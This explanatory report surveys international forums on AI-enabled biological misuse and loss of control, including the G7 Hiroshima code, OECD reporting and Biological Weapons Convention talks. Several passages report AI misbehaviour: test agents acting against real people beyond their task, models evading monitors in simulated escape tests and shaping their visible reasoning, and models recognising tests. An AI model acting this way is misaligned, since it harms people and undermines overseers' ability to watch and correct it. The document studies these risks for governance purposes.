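# Mapping the international forums that govern biological and loss-of-control risks from advanced AI

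## What are these risks, and what counts as international governance?

International governance of advanced AI is the body of treaties, declarations, company promises and technical standards through which states and firms try to manage the effects of very capable AI systems across borders. Two of the risks it addresses, biological misuse and loss of control, could be catastrophic. Biological misuse is the use of AI to help make, acquire or spread a biological agent in order to cause harm. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Both involve frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Biological misuse also involves biological design tools, models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms.

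Governments discussed both risks at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and their joint declaration listed misuse and problems of control among the dangers of frontier AI. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts prepare with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its 2026 edition is the closest governments have to a shared vocabulary for the two risks.

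### What the two terms cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks by how the harm comes about. It places biological weapons under "malicious use", which means using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm on purpose. Its glossary describes a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin "deliberately released to cause disease, death, or incapacitation" in people, animals, plants or microorganisms. If a laboratory worker follows a faulty AI-written procedure and catches an infection, the accident is a failure of safety and of the model's reliability rather than malicious use, because nobody intended harm.

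Loss of control appears in the same work under "malfunctions". It covers cases where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and getting control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this. The systems must be able to undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or copying themselves to new computers. They must also tend to use that ability. Finally, people must have deployed them where they have enough access and permissions to do damage.

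Definitions of loss of control vary. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues replace the phrase about cost with "no clear path to regaining control", which depends more on what people can see at the time than on how costly recovery would be. Their chapter also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer exercise control, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that ignored a stop command for an afternoon might meet that threshold but would fall far short of the one in the Safety Report.

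*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition of loss of control because it keeps emergency planning for catastrophic cases separate from everything else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that much of the literature never explains what "control" is, and so leaves unclear what people would be losing. This objection applies to both narrow and broad definitions. Without a clear meaning of "control", two delegations can agree to a sentence about loss of control and have different events in mind.

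Ordinary errors, such as invented legal citations and wrong medical diagnoses, are easy to set aside; Bengio and colleagues cover them in a separate chapter on reliability. Incidents with autonomous agents are harder to classify. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and that by 1 October it could resume most of its work. Staff could still halt the testing, so the incident was not loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, but it makes the subject less hypothetical.

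A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, and a person or a state normally directs it. It overlaps with loss of control because a system that resisted shutdown would probably need to be good at hacking. Military use is another separate category. A state that fields an AI-guided drone does so deliberately and under a chain of command, and diplomats discuss such weapons mainly in separate forums, such as meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The categories can still overlap. A government that used AI to develop a pathogen would be engaged in biological misuse, and a military system that its operators could not recall might become a case of loss of control.

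### What the evidence shows so far

Concern about both risks came before most of the evidence. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility of machines escaping human control, and the Bletchley summit met before anyone had run a large experiment on AI and laboratory skills. Three results from 2026 show roughly what researchers now know.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 77 used the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.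 The people assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the estimated benefit on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

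*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 hands-on skill was still a barrier that good advice did not remove. They provide little evidence about the models of December 2026, which are much more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon.

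The biological problem includes AI that designs genomes as well as chatbots that explain procedures. On 6 August 2026, a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute published in *Science* the first complete virus genomes designed by generative AI. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, animals or plants. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team built 285 of the designs and 16 worked, some killing bacteria better than a natural relative. The researchers hope the work will lead to treatments for resistant infections. They excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, and maintain that the resulting models cannot produce a genome dangerous to people.

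It is not yet clear how well the method would work for other viruses. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, *美国科学家用AI设计出新病毒* (2026), quotes the Oxford researcher Oliver Crook, who finds the new viruses broadly similar to natural ones and wants experiments with other kinds of virus before drawing conclusions about success rates. In a commentary published alongside the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University treat it as settled that AI can design viral genomes. They want governments to legally require companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, instead of relying on voluntary safeguards.

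The third result concerns oversight. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. In the technical paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than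 they had expected.

None of this shows that a model would try to escape human control unprompted. The enclosure test measured what models can do when instructed, which bears on the first of Bengio and colleagues' conditions but hardly at all on propensity. The test does weaken the common reassurance that people would notice in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that then-current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025, and capabilities may have changed considerably in the year since.

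### Why one country cannot contain either risk alone

An engineered pathogen would spread across borders as a natural one does, and the AI tools that might help someone make one have already spread internationally. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model offline, and nobody can recall it. National rules on DNA orders are similarly limited, because a buyer refused in one country can try a supplier in another.

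Loss of control is difficult for one country to manage alone, partly because a system running in one country's data centres can act on computers in another. Governments also have a reason to wait for each other, because one that makes its own companies slow down bears the burden alone and stays exposed to whatever companies abroad release. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues more generally in *Global Governance of AI* that harms from AI are "transboundary", so managing them takes an international regime.

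This argument is stronger for biology than for loss of control. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose models, so those two governments could together regulate most of the developers that create loss-of-control risk. Biological design tools come from university laboratories and small firms in many countries, so no two governments could regulate them all.

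The legal starting points differ even more. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, member states may not develop or hold biological weapons, with or without AI. How to prevent and detect violations as the technology changes remains an open question. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that efforts to strengthen the convention must now cover. No treaty covers loss of control, and there is no agreed threshold of capability or behaviour at which a government would have to step in. Bengio and colleagues doubt that one would be easy to set, and add that even after agreement it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed it. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could lead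 to human extinction.

Rules against biological misuse can target a perpetrator, but loss of control may happen without the developer intending it, so rules to prevent it have to apply to developers before any harm occurs. Evidence on both risks is hard to gather, for unrelated reasons. Testing whether AI helps with biological weapons could break security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers study harmless substitutes. Researchers who test for loss of control increasingly find that models can recognise when they are being tested.

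### Kinds of international instrument

A forum is a body or recurring meeting in which states or other parties discuss issues or make decisions. Its outcomes can bind participants tightly or hardly at all. Most of the texts on AI fall into four kinds of instrument.

- **Treaty.** A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. The Biological Weapons Convention is one.
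- **Political declaration.** Governments state a shared view or intention without taking on a legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is an example, and a government that ignored it would breach no law.
- **Voluntary commitment.** A company or government promises to do something and may later change its mind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and the company applied a higher level of protection to its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic wrote the policy and can rewrite it.
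- **Technical standard.** An expert body specifies how to do a task, often in enough detail for an auditor to check. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Using it is optional unless a law or a contract demands it.

Political scientists call overlapping rules and bodies like these, with none ranked above the rest, a regime complex. Biological weapons have a regime centred on a treaty, whereas loss of control has declarations, company policies and early standards but no central agreement or body.

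Even a treaty takes effect in stages. A state that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It accepts the treaty's obligations later, when it ratifies, usually after its parliament approves. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999. Carrying out a treaty also requires domestic laws, budgets and people to enforce those laws. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, then ran a vast secret weapons programme that violated it.

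How a forum makes decisions affects what it can produce. Many disarmament bodies work by consensus, which means a text passes only if no participant objects. A state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but a single government can also block it. In August 2022, Russia alone blocked the final document of the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after four weeks of negotiation. Drafters who expect an objection tend to soften the wording until the objection disappears, which is one reason consensus texts are often vague. Majority voting avoids the veto, but the states that lose the vote may be the ones whose laboratories or AI companies the text is about, and they can decline to follow it.

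## How do you find, record and compare the forums?

A survey of international forums lists the bodies that deal with a subject and gives the same facts about each so that readers can compare them. Compiling one for biological misuse and loss of control takes close reading, because the relevant passage is often a line or two in a long text about something else. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued an eight-page code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. One bullet point covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers AI models that copy themselves. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear, so a search for that phrase alone would miss the code.

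### Compiling the list

A researcher starts by writing down a question narrow enough to exclude unrelated topics. "Who governs AI?" is too broad because it also covers copyright, privacy and self-driving cars. A more useful question is which international bodies can change how governments or companies handle biological and loss-of-control risks, and what each body has agreed so far.

A forum qualifies for inclusion if its mandate or a text it has adopted covers biological or loss-of-control risks, or if it controls a step towards either. The second criterion matters most for biology. Someone who wants to make a virus may have to buy synthetic DNA, so a body that sets rules for screening DNA orders qualifies even if those rules never mention AI. For loss of control, the equivalent steps include testing a model before release and securing its weights.

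Texts on "human oversight" are a borderline case. Many statements of AI principles include it, but often for ordinary decisions such as loans or diagnoses, so counting them all would fill the survey with texts that have little bearing on a system that evades its operators. One solution is to grade each text by whether it names loss of control, covers part of it or only touches on it in general terms. Forums whose texts only touch on it go into a separate file of near misses, with the reason for each exclusion, so that critics can check the decision.

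Most forums on military AI also fall outside this map. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, produced a report in 2026. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* that the group's framework places few direct obligations on the companies developing autonomous capabilities. Even if every army followed the group's advice, a civilian laboratory could still lose control of a model. A military forum would qualify if it adopted a text about keeping control of AI systems in general, or about AI and biological weapons.

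Researchers then search mandates, adopted texts and participant lists. A mandate, usually a founding resolution or terms of reference, shows what a body may discuss. Researchers can search adopted texts for terms such as "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), "pathogen", "autonomous", "self-replicating" and "shut down". Participant lists lead to other forums through the participants' own publications. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists the G7 code and two sets of promises from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists bodies whose standards work the company contributes to, including the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group) and a working group on biological risk at the US standards agency NIST. A search of UN documents might not find either of those two bodies. The search can stop when a new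 round of leads turns up only forums that the researcher already has.

Two people should fill in each record separately and compare the results, since a disagreement often means that a definition needs revising. They should also check every entry against a primary document. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the reporting scheme for the G7 code. The OECD (2026) announced in May that more than 50 organisations, including the French developer Mistral AI, had pledged to report under a new version of the scheme. As of 19 November, the OECD's list of published reports had 35 from 2026, none of them from Mistral. A survey based on the announcement would have recorded Mistral's pledge as a report.

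Every entry also needs a date. Published counts of the scheme's first-year reports differ, but each is correct for its date. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers 20 reports, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives 25. Four more organisations reported in October and November 2025, and the Indian company Infosys added the last report of the year on 29 December.

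### A full record: the Hiroshima Process

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That October, its leaders welcomed the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of 11 actions for developers. The code included no way to find out who followed it. In 2024, the member governments called on the OECD to develop ways to monitor the code's voluntary application, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* (2024). The OECD launched a public reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and a revised version in May 2026.

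The table defines each field of a record and fills it in for this forum.

| Field | What to enter | Hiroshima Process, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members and absentees | Who takes part in decisions, and which important states or companies do not | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part. China is absent. By January 2026, 57 countries and one region had joined a supporting Friends Group. |
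| Mandate | What the founders set the body up to do | To promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide". The OECD's task is to monitor voluntary use of the code. |
| Words on biological misuse | An exact quotation, or "none" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks", such as ways that AI can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" who seek weapons |
| Words on loss of control | An exact quotation, or "none" | Risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
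| Legal force | Whether the text binds anyone, and whom | None. The code is "voluntary guidance" for organisations. |
| Decision rule | How a text passes | All G7 governments have to agree; they hold no formal vote. |
| Function | Assessing science, setting rules, reporting, verifying, responding to incidents or enforcing | Setting voluntary rules, and reporting |
| Access for outsiders | How people who are not members can take part | Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the 2024 pilot. Eligible organisations can submit reports at any time. |
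| Next decision date | When the body can next change something | No fixed date for revising the code. Reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will inform the OECD's next analysis. |

The function field separates activities that summaries often conflate. A body that collects reports does not necessarily verify them, and one that verifies them may have no power to punish anyone. The date field is mainly for advocates, who can do little to influence a forum that decided last month and will not meet again for two years.

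Exact quotation matters because much of a commitment's meaning depends on its verbs. Under the code, organisations that design tests of their systems "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", and the list of risks includes the biological and self-replication lines. The G7 set no level of danger at which a developer must stop. The biological line is about weapons, so it leaves out laboratory accidents. The code may also leave out some biological design tools, because it covers "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" and a specialised model from a university laboratory might not count as one.

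The line on self-replication covers only part of loss of control. Self-replication is one way a system could undermine human control, which is the first of the three conditions that the International AI Safety Report names. The code does not mention models that resist shutdown or deceive their overseers. Another item in the same list covers chain reactions that could harm a whole city, community or field of activity, but these are smaller in scale than the global catastrophes that worry some experts. A coder would therefore mark biological misuse as named and loss of control as partly covered.

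Developers should share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". In the OECD's vocabulary, AI actors are the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate AI, but a quick reader could take the phrase to mean AI systems that evade their controls.

### Who has reported, and what a report shows

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Amazon reported in 2025, and so did Google (OECD, 2025). The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, so the total is a poor measure of how much of frontier AI the scheme reaches.

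No Chinese company appears. Bogen and colleagues explain that an organisation had to be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is none of these. This is a serious limitation for loss of control, because Chinese companies are among the few that build the most capable models.

The reports from 2025 answer the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, a form with 39 questions in seven sections. The first question is how an organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". No question mentions biological weapons or self-replication, although the code names both. A company could therefore answer every question without mentioning either risk.

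Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refer the reader to sections of the company's website, and the report does not mention biological or loss-of-control risks by name. On the website, Anthropic lists capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and for autonomous AI research, each of which triggers stricter security and deployment measures. OpenAI gave a fuller answer on the same form, reporting that it evaluates models for chemical, biological, cybersecurity and "model autonomy" risks. It also reported that outside groups had tested its o1 model for scheming and for the ability to carry out tasks on its own, and it referred readers to a separate document for the findings.

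A shorter report does not therefore prove that safeguards are weaker. Bogen and colleagues found this pattern among leading developers generally, some of which referred readers to documents they had already published and gave less detail in the report itself. The 24 submissions they studied ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from planned ones, and few gave figures, such as error rates, that would let an outsider judge whether a safeguard works. A company can also change a linked page, leaving no record in the report of what the page used to contain.

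The OECD says that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A report therefore shows what a company is willing to state in public, but is weak evidence of what it does. Bogen and colleagues found that reporting can still help companies sort out responsibilities and notice gaps, though that benefit is hard to measure from outside.

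The 2026 version of the form fixes some of these faults. It combines tick-boxes with written answers, which makes comparison easier, and asks about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 described specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight described assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. The questions about agents are more relevant to loss of control than anything in the first form. But many of the agents do customer service or legal research, and the figures do not show whether any company tests for a system that would resist its operators.

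### Two common errors

Meetings are easy to count but can be mistaken for governance, so a survey is more accurate if it counts changes in what someone has agreed to do. For example, the Hiroshima Process featured at G7 meetings in Japan and Italy, at the 2025 Paris AI summit and on the margins of a 2026 ministerial meeting in Paris. Over those three years, the G7 changed what it asked of developers three times, with the code in October 2023, the first reporting form in February 2025 and the revised form in May 2026. None of these changes created a legal duty.

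The other error is to assume that a binding text must cover the risk. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, calls the Council of Europe's convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and names neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The Hiroshima code has wording on these risks but no legal force. If a survey had a single "strength" column, the convention would rank first, and a reader might suppose that it governed both risks.

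### What earlier surveys counted

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts proposals for new global bodies into seven models, ranging from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions. It matches them with examples from other fields, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The review catalogues types of institution that governments could build, but does not cover what existing forums have agreed on pathogens or runaway AI systems.

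The Future of Life Institute drew on that review for an online map of current initiatives. The map has seven "building blocks", including red lines, safety standards and benefit sharing, and grades what initiatives do on each as nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient. The institute found no initiative on emergency response or compliance mechanisms. A plain list of forums would not show these gaps, because it would include only bodies that exist. The map is undated and still lists the UN's scientific panel on AI as "forthcoming", so a researcher should check its gaps against newer texts. The grades also don't distinguish an initiative that is "insufficient" because its text is vague from one that is "insufficient" because it is voluntary.

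*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, covers research rather than forums. It estimates that it captures "at best ~70%" of the work on many of its questions, partly because much of that work is unpublished. Surveys of forums are incomplete for a similar reason. Governments and experts hold some talks in private and publish little or nothing about them, so a method that depends on adopted texts will miss or understate them. An honest survey lists the private talks it knows about and marks their wording fields "unknown" rather than "none".

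Documents also reveal little about why a forum stalls. Ebner and colleagues, four students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, combined desk research with a survey of experts and interviews. Their respondents blamed a lack of political priority, legal authority, technical knowledge and shared interests. The students concluded that cooperation was most feasible on training, incident reporting and a common vocabulary of risk, which do not require anyone to reveal sensitive details. Their results are more useful for interpreting a record than for filling one in, and they are not specific to biological misuse or loss of control because the students' definition of catastrophic risk also includes warfare, disinformation and economic disruption.

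### One central body or many?

A researcher can compare the records to see where forums overlap and where none has acted. Scholars of international institutions have long asked whether such overlaps are a problem. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex in a 2004 study of the rules on plant genetic resources. One agreement gave countries control over the plants on their territory, another required patent protection for some inventions based on them, and a third created a shared pool of crop seeds. Where the agreements conflicted, governments took their demands to whichever forum suited them, a practice known as forum shopping. Some governments promoted a rule in one forum because it conflicted with a rule in another and might force a change there.

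In 2011 Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change. They placed regime complexes midway between a single integrated system and a set of unconnected arrangements, and argued that they arise because states' interests differ and nobody knows in advance which rules will work. In their view, a loose system can treat separate problems differently and change one part without renegotiating the whole agreement. They also warned that a complex can be incoherent and hard to hold to account.

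In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI suggested a single institution for superintelligence, equivalent to the IAEA, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. The paper defends a regime complex instead because AI needs progress on several fronts at once, membership can vary with the subject, and governments can start work without waiting for a treaty. It concedes that this arrangement can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that rivals such as the United States and China may use separate bodies to undermine each other. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because disputes among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation there.

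Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the same choice in 2020 in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drawing on lessons from trade, environmental and security bodies. They argued that a central institution could carry more political weight and would be cheaper for small states, which cannot send diplomats to dozens of meetings. It could also be slow to set up and slow to adapt, and it would face a trade-off between strict rules and broad membership, because strict rules put members off. They concluded that an institution's design matters more than centralisation itself, and that being locked into a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

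The Hiroshima record supports part of each argument. The G7 and the OECD went from a summit to a working reporting scheme in 21 months without a treaty, as fast as one would expect from Carnegie's paper. They did this with a small membership that does not include China, and without verification, so the scheme cannot show whether a safeguard works.

The better arrangement may also differ between the two risks. Carnegie's argument for working on several fronts fits biology well, since DNA suppliers, laboratories and software developers need separate rules and expertise. It is weaker for loss of control, where there are few developers and a single one outside the rules could defeat their purpose. A single body would make more sense for that risk if the United States and China both joined. If either refused, the body would lack a key member, as the G7 code does, and would probably have taken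 longer to set up.

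## What does the Biological Weapons Convention do about AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons based on their purpose, regardless of how they are made, so it already covers a pathogen designed with AI. It has no rules on AI models themselves or on loss of control. Its 189 member states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) have been negotiating since 2023 over how to strengthen it, and one of their plans is a scientific body that could advise them on AI. The last session before their deadline opened on 7 December 2026, and no result is out yet.

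### What the convention bans

Article I of the 1972 text commits each member state "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", for which it has no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Article I does not explicitly ban their use, but the member states declared in 1996 that the ban covers it.

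Lawyers call this wording the general-purpose criterion. Because the drafters wrote a test of purpose instead of listing the diseases they feared, such as anthrax and plague, the ban applies to organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. The viruses that Brian Hie's team designed with AI are legal because the team made them to fight bacteria. A government that used the same method to design a virus against enemy soldiers would breach Article I, even if the genome resembled nothing in nature.

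Software with peaceful uses falls outside the ban. A biological design tool is neither an agent nor a means of delivery, so a university can build and publish one without breaching the convention, even if others could misuse it. The convention also does not define the point at which a design on a computer becomes "development" of a weapon. Several other articles could matter for AI:

| Article | What member states must do | How it could apply to AI |
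|---|---|---|
| III | Transfer banned items to nobody, and help no other state to acquire them | A government that knowingly lent AI tools to another state's weapons programme would be in breach. |
| IV | Prohibit and prevent banned activity on their own territory | This is the convention's only route to companies and individuals. Each government chooses its own laws. |
| V and VI | Consult each other about problems; a state that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council | Any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation. |
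| VII | Help a member that a breach has put in danger, if the Security Council finds that it is in danger | The duty is the same whatever tool someone used to design the agent. |
| X | Exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes | Developing countries could cite it when they ask for access to AI tools for biology. |

Governments have rarely used the complaint procedure. Russia used it in 2022 to accuse the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine, and the Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation.

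### Verification and the collapse of 2001

UN Secretary-General Guterres said in a video message on 7 December that the convention has no permanent body to assess science and technology, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, has four staff, and member states created one of those posts only for 2023 to 2027. The equivalent body for chemical weapons employs about 500 people, including inspectors. Members of the biological convention are supposed to report each year on matters such as high-security laboratories, but many file nothing and no inspector checks the reports that are filed. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the result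 a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

Even so, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, gives the convention a major part of the credit. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, attributes this instead to the weapons themselves, which are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. Both explanations could be right, but Lewis's would not apply to a group that did not care whether it survived.

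Member states once came close to agreeing on a verification system. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By 2001 the group had a draft that would have required governments to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and trade secrets.

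The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one refusal ended the talks. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) recalls that some delegations wanted to continue and could have under a different decision rule. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, but it might have created an inspectorate that the United States could join later. Nobody ever cancelled the group's mandate, so it still formally exists.

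Fluegel reports that some experts now doubt whether anyone can verify compliance with the ban. The same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so a visitor to a laboratory may not be able to tell which one its owners intend to make.

### The Working Group and its draft report

Verification stayed off the agenda until the convention's Ninth Review Conference in 2022, when member states created a Working Group open to all of them. Its task is to recommend "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" on seven topics:

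- international cooperation under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance to a member in danger, under Article VII
- organisation and finance

The conference also asked for recommendations on two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. Agreement on the first depends partly on agreement on the second. *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that each state has so far decided for itself what Article X requires, and many developing countries want a body that turns its promise of cooperation into projects. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the texts on the two mechanisms would mirror each other, which CBW Events reads as a sign of how closely the two are linked politically.

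The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, proposes a further working group on compliance and verification, and a secretariat of seven instead of four. Its section on science encourages governments to stay vigilant about "emerging and converging technologies" but does not mention AI. Most of its wording is mild, with states "encouraged" to share their views, write voluntary codes of conduct and scan for new threats. Even if the group adopts the report, a Review Conference would still have to approve its recommendations.

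Delegates track agreement on the draft by colour. When they agree on a passage in an informal meeting, the secretariat highlights it in yellow. If the plenary, the formal meeting of all delegations, then accepts it, the highlight changes to green. Unsettled text stays white, with rival proposals in square brackets. Green text is still provisional, because delegations are not bound by any part unless they agree on the whole draft.

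In August 2026, for example, delegates disagreed about who should receive the scientific mechanism's reports, and how often. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of the debate on 18 August, records the United States proposing annual reports to the yearly Meeting of States Parties. Russia and Cuba objected to giving that meeting a role, and Iran wanted the advice to go to the five-yearly Review Conference. The British delegate replied that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine their value. The next day, a small group led by Pakistan agreed on a compromise that gives "states parties" a report every year, without naming a meeting, and gives the Review Conference a compilation. The plenary then marked the three paragraphs green.

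The conference had asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, but only about half of the draft was green that December. The green share reached about 70% in February 2026 and 90.6% on 18 August. When the session closed on 21 August, the chair announced that 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. Another 4.7% was in brackets.

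These percentages overstate how close the group is to a deal, because they measure the length of text, and the hardest disputes can be over two words. Yellow text can also become disputed again. On the first day in August, delegations refused in plenary to accept several passages they had settled informally. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, ended the session early and told them to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

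### What was still in dispute

Meyer kept the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and sanctions out of the August plenaries because these subjects were blocking progress on everything else.

**Consensus.** The Working Group decides by consensus, and some delegations want the same rule in whatever it creates. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the February draft had the Review Conference choosing the scientific mechanism's broad themes "by consensus". Several delegates wanted to delete the phrase because the group would otherwise be telling the conference how to run itself, but others insisted on keeping it. In August Russia withheld its agreement to several passages until other delegations accepted an unrelated paragraph. The dispute over consensus may be the most important one for AI, because a consensus rule inside the scientific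 mechanism could let one government keep an unwelcome subject off the mechanism's agenda.

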